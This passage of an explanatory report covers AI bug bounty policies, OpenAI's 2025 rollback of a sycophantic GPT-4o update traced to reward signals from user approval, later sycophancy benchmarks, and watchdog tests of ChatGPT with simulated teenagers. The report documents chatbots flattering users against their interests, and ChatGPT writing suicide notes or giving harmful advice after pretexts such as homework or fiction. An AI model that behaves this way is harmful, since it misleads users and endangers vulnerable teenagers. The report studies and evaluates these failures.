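- **Google** opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000. As SecurityWeek reported, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google wants people to report problems with content through the products themselves.
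- **OpenAI** had rewarded 409 security flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, when it added a safety programme in March 2026. The new programme covers problems such as an attacker taking over a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks remain outside it, although OpenAI (2026) sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.
- **Anthropic** has been more willing to receive jailbreaks. In May 2025 it opened an invitation-only scheme to test the defences of Claude Opus 4, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It later began accepting reports of jailbreaks that could help hackers misuse Claude Fable 5. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its separate disclosure programme and directed all its reports to its bug bounty.

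Microsoft and Meta were also among the nine vendors that the 2025 study classed as active supporters of AI reports. Microsoft had published a table for rating how serious an AI flaw was.

### Why chatbot behaviour fits the route badly

OpenAI will consider flaws outside its safety programme's listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The flaw that exposed part of a model met that test because the companies could restrict an API option. The training-data leak met it only in part, since OpenAI could block a prompt but had no quick way to remove the memorised data from the model.

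Many complaints about chatbots fail at an earlier stage, because the evaluator and the developer may not agree that anything is broken. In one exchange that CCDH reported, ChatGPT declined to write a realistic suicide note, then wrote a fictional one because the girl had said it was for a presentation. CCDH counted the answer as harmful, but a developer might defend it as help with schoolwork, and a rule strict enough to prevent it could also obstruct a novelist or a teacher. Developers do regard jailbreaks as failures, but Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe one is.

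Security policies also tend to treat the user as the possible attacker. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense for an adult who tricks a chatbot into being rude, but not for a distressed teenager, who would be harmed in their own session.

Waiting ninety days to disclose a data leak keeps the method from people who would abuse it. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to ordinary users, the same delay leaves parents unaware of the risk and mainly spares the company embarrassment. A short private notice could still let the developer correct a mistake in the test or make an urgent repair, but a longer wait is hard to justify unless the developer has agreed to a specific change.

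## The withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users publicly complained was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence or their own interests. Nobody had given OpenAI 90 days' private notice about the problem.

### From release to rollback

Before fully releasing an update, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users to see how they react, which is known as an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the most successful candidate update in April was called HH internally. Users in the trial preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

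Users began complaining almost immediately after OpenAI released HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, to everyone. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

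OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started the rollback on Monday. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new prompts, and Goldman (2025) quotes them in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

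The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

### How users' approval became a training target

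OpenAI first explained briefly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and published a longer explanation on 2 May. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

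An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose honest criticism of a poor business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while flattery scores 0.4 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, honesty scores higher, 0.8 to 0.4. If the two signals count equally, flattery scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55, even though the primary signal still favours honesty as strongly as before.

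OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

### What the launch process missed

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and in the A/B test. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, even though sycophancy went against its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave.

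Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because trial users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The published accounts disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had the information it needed and gave more weight to the usage figures.

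### Research came first, but the outcry moved the company

Researchers had been publishing on sycophancy for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the early work. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested whether five AI assistants matched their answers to users' views, backed down when users disputed a fact, or copied users' mistakes.

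The 2023 work had identified something close to the cause of OpenAI's trouble. According to Georgetown Law's summary, systems trained to imitate human preferences often favoured a convincing sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. Sets of test questions were public, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Yet OpenAI had not measured sycophancy before a launch.

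Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what the tests would have shown if the company had run them. The one outside result from around that time is not reassuring. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test models from five companies for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy, according to VentureBeat's *Darkness rising the hidden dangers of AI sycophancy and dark patterns*. The researchers presumably tested an earlier version, in which case the score was out of date as soon as OpenAI changed the model.

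The rollback is therefore fairly strong evidence that publicity can lead a developer to change a model, but only indirect evidence that evaluations can. OpenAI also had internal data that weekend, but its data had been favourable on Thursday, and the main new development was the reaction of users. The company thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Research helped mainly by giving critics a name and an explanation for the fault. Critics could also hold OpenAI to its own written standard, as Adler did when he pointed Goldman to the Model Spec's section on sycophancy.

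This was an easy case for public pressure because anyone could reproduce the fault with a silly question, the people complaining were customers, OpenAI had an older version ready to restore, and the flattery was irritating. In March, Altman and other executives had received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but later that month OpenAI released GG, the version it restored in April.

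A public outcry can reveal behaviour that users dislike, but it often misses behaviour that pleases users while harming them, because those users are less likely to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Evaluators can test for that kind of harm without waiting for users to object.

### OpenAI's promises and the GPT-5 figures

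On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and faults of personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Nearly three months later Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them.

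The first detailed figures appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025), published with its next main model. OpenAI had scored sample answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, a deeper change than a new system prompt. On a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

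These results show that OpenAI had begun to measure the problem, which it had failed to do in April. They are weaker evidence that it had fixed the problem, because OpenAI did not publish the test messages or say whether the test used the same scoring method as training. If it did, the model had been trained to score well on the test.

Kirgis and colleagues found a smaller improvement in their outside tests, which scored replies for overt praise and other behaviours. In the chat window, the average praise score fell by about half, from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5, according to figures quoted by Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The two studies used different conversations and scales, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found an improvement. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply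 and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. They found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got the model back.

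OpenAI had thus yielded to public pressure in opposite directions within four months, more quickly the second time. The users who objected told OpenAI that they needed time to move their creative work to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. They did not necessarily want flattery as such, but warmth is difficult to separate from flattery in practice.

OpenAI had given usage figures more weight than its testers' doubts in April, and usage still mattered a great deal to the company that autumn. In mid-October, two months after the parents of the teenager Adam Raine had sued the company over his suicide, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. That same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not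 connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered what its admirers had asked for, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It did not give sycophancy as the reason. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's popularity, because most ChatGPT users did not pay and so could not choose it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so even 0.1% would be at least a few hundred thousand people. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through the API after its removal from ChatGPT.

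### What outside tests have found since

Within weeks of the rollback, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most influential new test, ELEPHANT. It measures how far a model protects a user's self-image when criticism would be more useful. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, whereas ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, which may have no single correct answer.

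The researchers gave eight models 3,027 open-ended questions and compared their answers with people's answers. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models took the writer's side 42% of the time on average. For example, GPT-4o told a writer who had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins that their intention to clean up was "commendable".

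Sycophancy tests sometimes conflict, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever result it preferred. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT, but another 2025 study, which tested agreement on factual questions, had ranked Gemini the most sycophantic.

Of the studies that use ELEPHANT's method, Klem and Peters's is the latest and the most relevant to ordinary users, because it covers the consumer products as well as the API. They used 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and 1,000 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from both sides. They counted a model as sycophantic on a pair if it told both people they were in the right.

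| Share of answers or pairs judged sycophantic, 2026 | Consumer product | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek (V4 Flash) | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Among the consumer products, ChatGPT had the highest rate of sycophancy, more than a year after the rollback. The percentages combine four different behaviours, and some of what they count, such as softening a criticism, may be ordinary politeness. They also can't show whether ChatGPT has improved since 2025, because the original ELEPHANT study used different questions for most of its measures and Klem and Peters did not test GPT-4o. The study by Klem and Peters most clearly shows that, for three of the four companies, testing through the API would have made the product look less sycophantic than it was.

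The best evidence on the trend over time comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, the imbalance fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If the embarrassment of April 2025 had led the whole industry to train this tendency out, the fall should have been larger. However, the researchers tested the models through the API with their own system prompt, so they would have missed any fixes that companies made only in their consumer apps.

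Conlon and Schwardmann also cast some doubt on whether customers will always reward more flattery. Participants in their experiment found a chatbot that was made more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. OpenAI's trial users had liked HH, but it differed from its predecessor in many ways, so they may have liked something other than the flattery. Perhaps existing models already flatter people about as much as most of them want, which would explain both why participants disliked extra flattery and why users protested when GPT-5 flattered them less.

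Researchers also disagree about how much harm sycophancy does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together after talking to a chatbot, even though it was biased towards what each already thought. Most of the tasks in that experiment were economic decisions, and advice about a quarrel may well work differently.

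Reducing a model's sycophancy can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also raised the rate of failures for coldness from 0.9% to 15.5% in GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's customers had complained of similar coldness in August 2025. These results come from changing the models' instructions, and training might reduce sycophancy with less added coldness.

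### Flattery that is harder to notice

Esben Kran, the lead author of DarkBench, told VentureBeat he feared that companies might respond to the rollback by making their models' flattery subtler, "without the public noticing". Adler described how this could happen unintentionally. A developer that trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

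Some of the later evidence fits this worry. Overt praise fell by about half between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but Klem and Peters found that GPT-5.3 very often softened its criticism or accepted a user's one-sided account. These subtle forms were not new, however. In 2025, ELEPHANT found them at high rates in models trained before the outcry, including GPT-4o. Criticism may have removed only the flattery that people could see and left the subtle forms unchanged.

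To find out, someone would have to measure both overt praise and quiet agreement in successive versions of the same consumer product. It is too late to do this for GPT-4o, the subject of the original debate, because it is no longer in ChatGPT and its API version behaved quite differently from the ChatGPT version in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

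## Tests of ChatGPT and Meta AI with simulated teenagers

In July 2025, when GPT-4o was still the main model in ChatGPT, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested how the chatbot answered children. CCDH researchers opened three free accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the United States. Bridget was depressed and thinking about suicide, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. CCDH published the results in *Fake Friend* in August 2025. OpenAI has since added several protections for teenagers, and both CCDH and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, have tested ChatGPT again.

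### The test with three invented teenagers

*Fake Friend* combined two tests. In the first, the researchers used the teenagers' accounts to work through 20 prepared prompts for each character, in conversations of up to two hours. They sometimes accepted ChatGPT's own suggestions about what to ask next. When ChatGPT refused a request, they claimed the information was for a friend or a presentation. They counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and 45 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful answer. Within two minutes, ChatGPT advised Bridget on how to cut herself "safely", and after 72 minutes it wrote suicide notes for her.

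In the second test, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through the API and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Nearly half of the harmful answers ended with a suggested follow-up, such as a more personalised diet plan.

News coverage tended to treat the two tests as one. Education Week (2025), for example, reported that the fake teenagers' prompts had produced the 1,200 responses. But the API test did not use the teenagers' accounts, and only one of the 60 prompts stated an age. The 53% figure therefore describes GPT-4o's answers to prompts that almost never stated an age, not ChatGPT's answers to users registered as 13.

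The figure also rests on less evidence than 1,200 answers would suggest. Of the 60 prompts, 36 produced harmful answers almost 18 times out of 20 on average, and the other 24 never did. Repeating each prompt 20 times added little information, so the result depended mostly on which prompts CCDH chose. A different 60 of the same kind could plausibly have moved the figure by ten percentage points in either direction. The prompts also ranged from requests for help hiding an eating disorder from parents to questions about what legal highs are or whether steroids make people taller. A parent might welcome honest answers to those questions.

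These objections cast more doubt on the percentage than on the transcripts, because a chatbot should not write a suicide note for a 13-year-old, whatever the average across 60 prompts.

OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations but gave no timetable for fixes, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. A month earlier, PBS reported, Altman had said that "emotional overreliance" on the chatbot was really common among young people and that OpenAI was trying to study it.

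The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had also found that ChatGPT neither checked users' ages nor offered parental controls. In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), CCDH asked OpenAI to enforce its own rules on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and to introduce meaningful age restrictions.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's new protections

On 26 August 2025, about three weeks after the first news stories on *Fake Friend*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself in April. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Among other things, they asked the court to order age verification and parental controls.

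OpenAI published a post the same day about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company planned to introduce parental controls "soon" but gave no date, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Over the following year it made these changes:

| Date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts to parents | Product feature |
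| October 2025 | Update to ChatGPT's main model | The model itself |
| December 2025 | Under-18 section of the Model Spec | Written policy |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Product feature |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Settings, instructions, filters and features |
| 10 September 2026 | Alerts to parents about eating disorders | Product feature |

The parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours of use, and turn off voice conversations or image generation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also began checking for signs of self-harm so it could alert parents, and sending emotional conversations to more restrictive models.

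OpenAI said its October update reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. The company set the standard and graded the answers itself, and the figure covered users of all ages, so it doesn't show how much safer the product became for a 13-year-old.

OpenAI wrote the under-18 section of the Model Spec with the American Psychological Association. The section puts teenagers' safety first even where that conflicts with the chatbot's other functions, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers who have registered as adults by estimating a user's age from signals such as the times of day they use ChatGPT and the subjects they discuss.

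The Raines' lawsuit makes it hard to tell whether CCDH prompted OpenAI to introduce parental controls. CCDH publicised the lack of controls in August, and OpenAI introduced them less than two months later. But OpenAI had promised them on the day the Raines sued, in a post that mentioned recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. Officials were also pressing the company. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Meta and several other companies to provide information about how their chatbots affect children, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about safety. eWeek attributed the new section of the Model Spec to pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents.

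The lawsuit probably influenced the timing of OpenAI's response more than the test did, because it concerned a real child and threatened the company with damages. CCDH's work may still have mattered, because its researchers had obtained comparable answers within a couple of hours, which made it harder to dismiss Adam's conversations as an isolated case. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens a year later, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of what ChatGPT had told CCDH's invented teenagers.

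### Early checks on the new protections

The first outside tests of ChatGPT's parental controls found delays. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and found that alerts often took more than 24 hours to reach parents. The following month, the Family Online Safety Institute tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, Zhu reported weaknesses in checking users' ages, delays before settings took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases made inside the chat.

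Also in November, Common Sense Media and a laboratory at Stanford Medicine tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on a wider range of mental health problems. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still failed to recognise conditions such as anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said in the announcement that companies had concentrated on suicide prevention. The developers seem to have improved their chatbots most on the subject that had dominated the news and the lawsuits, much as the facial analysis companies improved at the one task scored in the 2018 audit.

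In *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published in October 2025, CCDH sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, reports that CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful. The result was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had presented GPT-5 as the safer model. But with only 120 answers from each model, chance alone could produce a gap of that size fairly often.

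The models differed much more in how often they tried to continue the conversation. According to CCDH's slides, which Better Internet for Kids (2026) published, GPT-5 suggested follow-ups in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. The gap is far too large to be chance and may reflect a new tendency to end answers by offering more help. That tendency is worrying when the question is about overdoses, even if it is harmless when someone asks for a recipe.

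Based on the date of its report, CCDH probably tested GPT-5 before OpenAI's October update. The test date could matter a great deal, because Kirgis and colleagues found in API tests that GPT-5 improved sharply between August and October 2025.

### ChatGPT before and after the August 2026 launch

OpenAI described ChatGPT for Teens as having stronger built-in protections. Child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* disagreed about its merits, but all wanted extensive independent testing. Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors and asked for evidence that it worked.

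Their organisation was well placed to look for that evidence because its Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT between 13 July and 17 August 2026, just before the new features arrived. The institute repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly between them. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the institute's results and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

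#### Answers to teenagers in crisis

The tests included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. They decided this before seeing any answers, so the testers could not adjust the standard to suit the results.

| Share of answers to the 201 crisis prompts | Before launch | After launch |
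|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

If each percentage is based on one answer per prompt, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is about 4 points. The small fall in offers of any resource could therefore be chance, while the falls of 10 points probably reflect a real change. Rates for some topics changed much more than the averages. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of answers about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. Its rate rose from 4% to 58% for substance use and fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm.

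The clearest change was that ChatGPT asked fewer questions. Before the launch, it often asked whether the teenager felt faint or had taken anything, as a doctor would. Afterwards it rarely asked such questions, even when a tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering.

Answers had also become about half as long, which may explain several of these results, since a short answer has less room for a question and a phone number. Although the answers were shorter, their average reading level on matched prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth grade, partly because of clinical vocabulary. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) that the experts thought needed none.

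ChatGPT's refusals were much more reliable. It refused all explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay in both rounds, and it generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. Clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound, and some of it better than before. In one conversation, it declined to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, refused to help her hide her behaviour, and repeatedly advised her to tell her mother and see a doctor.

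#### Alerts, homework and friendliness

The institute linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. In the main tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis message, and two came after it, within an hour of testing on the subject. Four alerts are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that OpenAI had at least reduced the delay that Common Sense Media had criticised the previous October.

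The homework features made little difference to anyone who wanted to avoid the work. When Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, was off, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Parents could set Study Hours, during which new conversations started in Study mode, but a teenager could leave the mode by deleting the tag "@study" from a message. Quiet Hours, which shut the app down at times parents chose, worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone.

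OpenAI had updated the under-18 section of its Model Spec for the launch, telling the model not to imply that it has feelings or to encourage emotional dependence. The institute checked this with 168 prompts on two accounts and found that most answers were functionally identical before and after. In both rounds, a tester who said friends were worried about how much she talked to ChatGPT got the reply "You don't have to stop talking to me." Torney told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version didn't act very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of noticing.

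Age prediction also failed in the institute's tests. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle school and locker combinations from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 when a tester said so, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. OpenAI may require more history before it reclassifies an account, but a child who had lied about their age would have gone a week without the protections.

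#### OpenAI's objection and the institute's funding

OpenAI reviewed a draft before publication and told the institute that a parent can receive alerts only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argued that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate." The institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

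OpenAI's objection is serious for the findings about alerts on new accounts, but it doesn't affect those about the hotlines, the missing questions, the homework or the friendliness, which don't depend on a link to a parent. After raising the objection, OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page, which changed the documentation but not the product. This is the change most directly traceable to an outside test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers.

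Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that its funders include makers of the technologies it tests, and says it keeps full control over what it publishes. The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product, so the funding does not appear to have softened this evaluation. It could still affect less visible decisions, such as which products the institute tests.

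#### What the repeated test can establish

The institute used the same prompts, the same kinds of accounts and the real consumer product in both rounds, so they are much better evidence of change than two separate studies would be. It acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the rounds, in which case the new settings might not be responsible for the differences. It also acknowledges that it did not calculate how often its raters agreed and that it ran all the tests from the San Francisco Bay Area.

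The tests also measured the effects of a product launch, not of publishing an evaluation, so they can't show why OpenAI built ChatGPT for Teens. Some of its features match earlier complaints. For instance, CCDH and Common Sense Media both drew attention to eating disorders in 2025, and OpenAI began sending alerts about them in September 2026. But OpenAI could equally have got the idea from parents, regulators or its own staff. A comparison group would have been hard to find, because the two organisations had by then criticised most popular chatbots.

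### CCDH's second study and why 53% minus 41% is not the answer

CCDH, which changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again from 13 to 16 October 2026. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* gives the fullest description of the method. The researchers set up free accounts for four simulated 13-year-olds, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They put the same 30 questions to every account, starting a new conversation each time, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

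They then returned to the 71 safe answers and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often claiming that the question was for homework, research or fiction. This produced harmful answers in another 49 cases, bringing the total to 98 out of 120 (82%). OpenAI paused the Irish teenager's account partway through, and CCDH counted the unfinished attempts as safe, so the total might otherwise have been higher.

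CCDH published the results on 23 November as *Safety Not Found*. According to Newsroom America's summary of the CCDH press release, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group attributed the higher figure to simple bypass techniques. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) similarly described researchers disguising risky prompts. The techniques were simple, but trying them for 20 minutes takes a lot of persistence. As Brinsa points out, neither percentage shows how often an ordinary teenager would get a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that CCDH does not apply its method consistently across AI products.

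It is tempting to subtract 41% from 53% and conclude that ChatGPT became 12 points safer between the two studies. But they measured different things:

| | *Fake Friend*, July 2025 | *Safety Not Found*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for the main figure | API, without teenage accounts | ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds |
| Prompts | 60, each sent 20 times | 30, each sent from four accounts |
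| Harmful answers without persuasion | 53% | 41% |
| Harmful answers with persuasion, in ChatGPT itself | 75% of prompts | 82% of attempts |

Switching between the API and the chat window could by itself explain the difference, since other researchers have found that a model can behave very differently in the two. *Fake Friend* offers weak evidence of such a gap, although its conversations in the chat window also involved persuasion. The choice of prompts also affects the results. GPT-4o scored 53% in *Fake Friend* and 43% in CCDH's comparison with GPT-5 a few months later, a gap almost as large as the supposed improvement. With only 60 different prompts in one study and 30 in the other, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 11 percentage points.

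Comparing the two tests that used persuasion in ChatGPT itself suggests the opposite conclusion, since the rate rose from 75% in 2025 to 82% in 2026. But this comparison is no more reliable, because the researchers allowed more time per question in 2026. They had up to two hours for 20 prompts in 2025, or about six minutes each, and up to 20 minutes for a single question in 2026.

CCDH could measure future changes in the product's responses with little effort by sending its original 60 prompts from new teenage accounts every few months. It is too late to obtain a full baseline from 2025.

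CCDH's 41% is also hard to reconcile with the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding, from tests a few weeks earlier, that ChatGPT generally refused to facilitate self-harm or eating disorders. The two groups used different questions and definitions. CCDH looked for any answer that could do harm, while the institute put more weight on whether ChatGPT recognised a crisis and directed the teenager to help. Some answers in CCDH's test contained both a crisis resource and dangerous information, so they could fail CCDH's test but pass the institute's.

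Brinsa reports that CCDH left its accounts linked for at least a day before testing began, so OpenAI's three-hour explanation for missing parental alerts can't apply to them. The British and Irish parents each received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. This is evidence against the institute's theory that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, and it partly supports OpenAI's explanation. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers checked for at least five days after testing ended. The system can evidently send alerts quickly for a new account but doesn't do so reliably, and an outsider can't tell why. Human reviewers decide whether to contact a parent, so their decisions, rather than the software, may explain the differences.

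No parent received an alert about eating disorders, even though OpenAI had introduced such alerts a month earlier and CCDH judged half of the first answers on that subject harmful. A CCDH press release carried by Newsroom America says ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". That is fair if each conversation counts as a case, but it obscures that two of the four families did get a warning. According to the same release, Oregon, which had sued OpenAI the week before, was using *Fake Friend* in its case.

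### Meta's changes in August 2025

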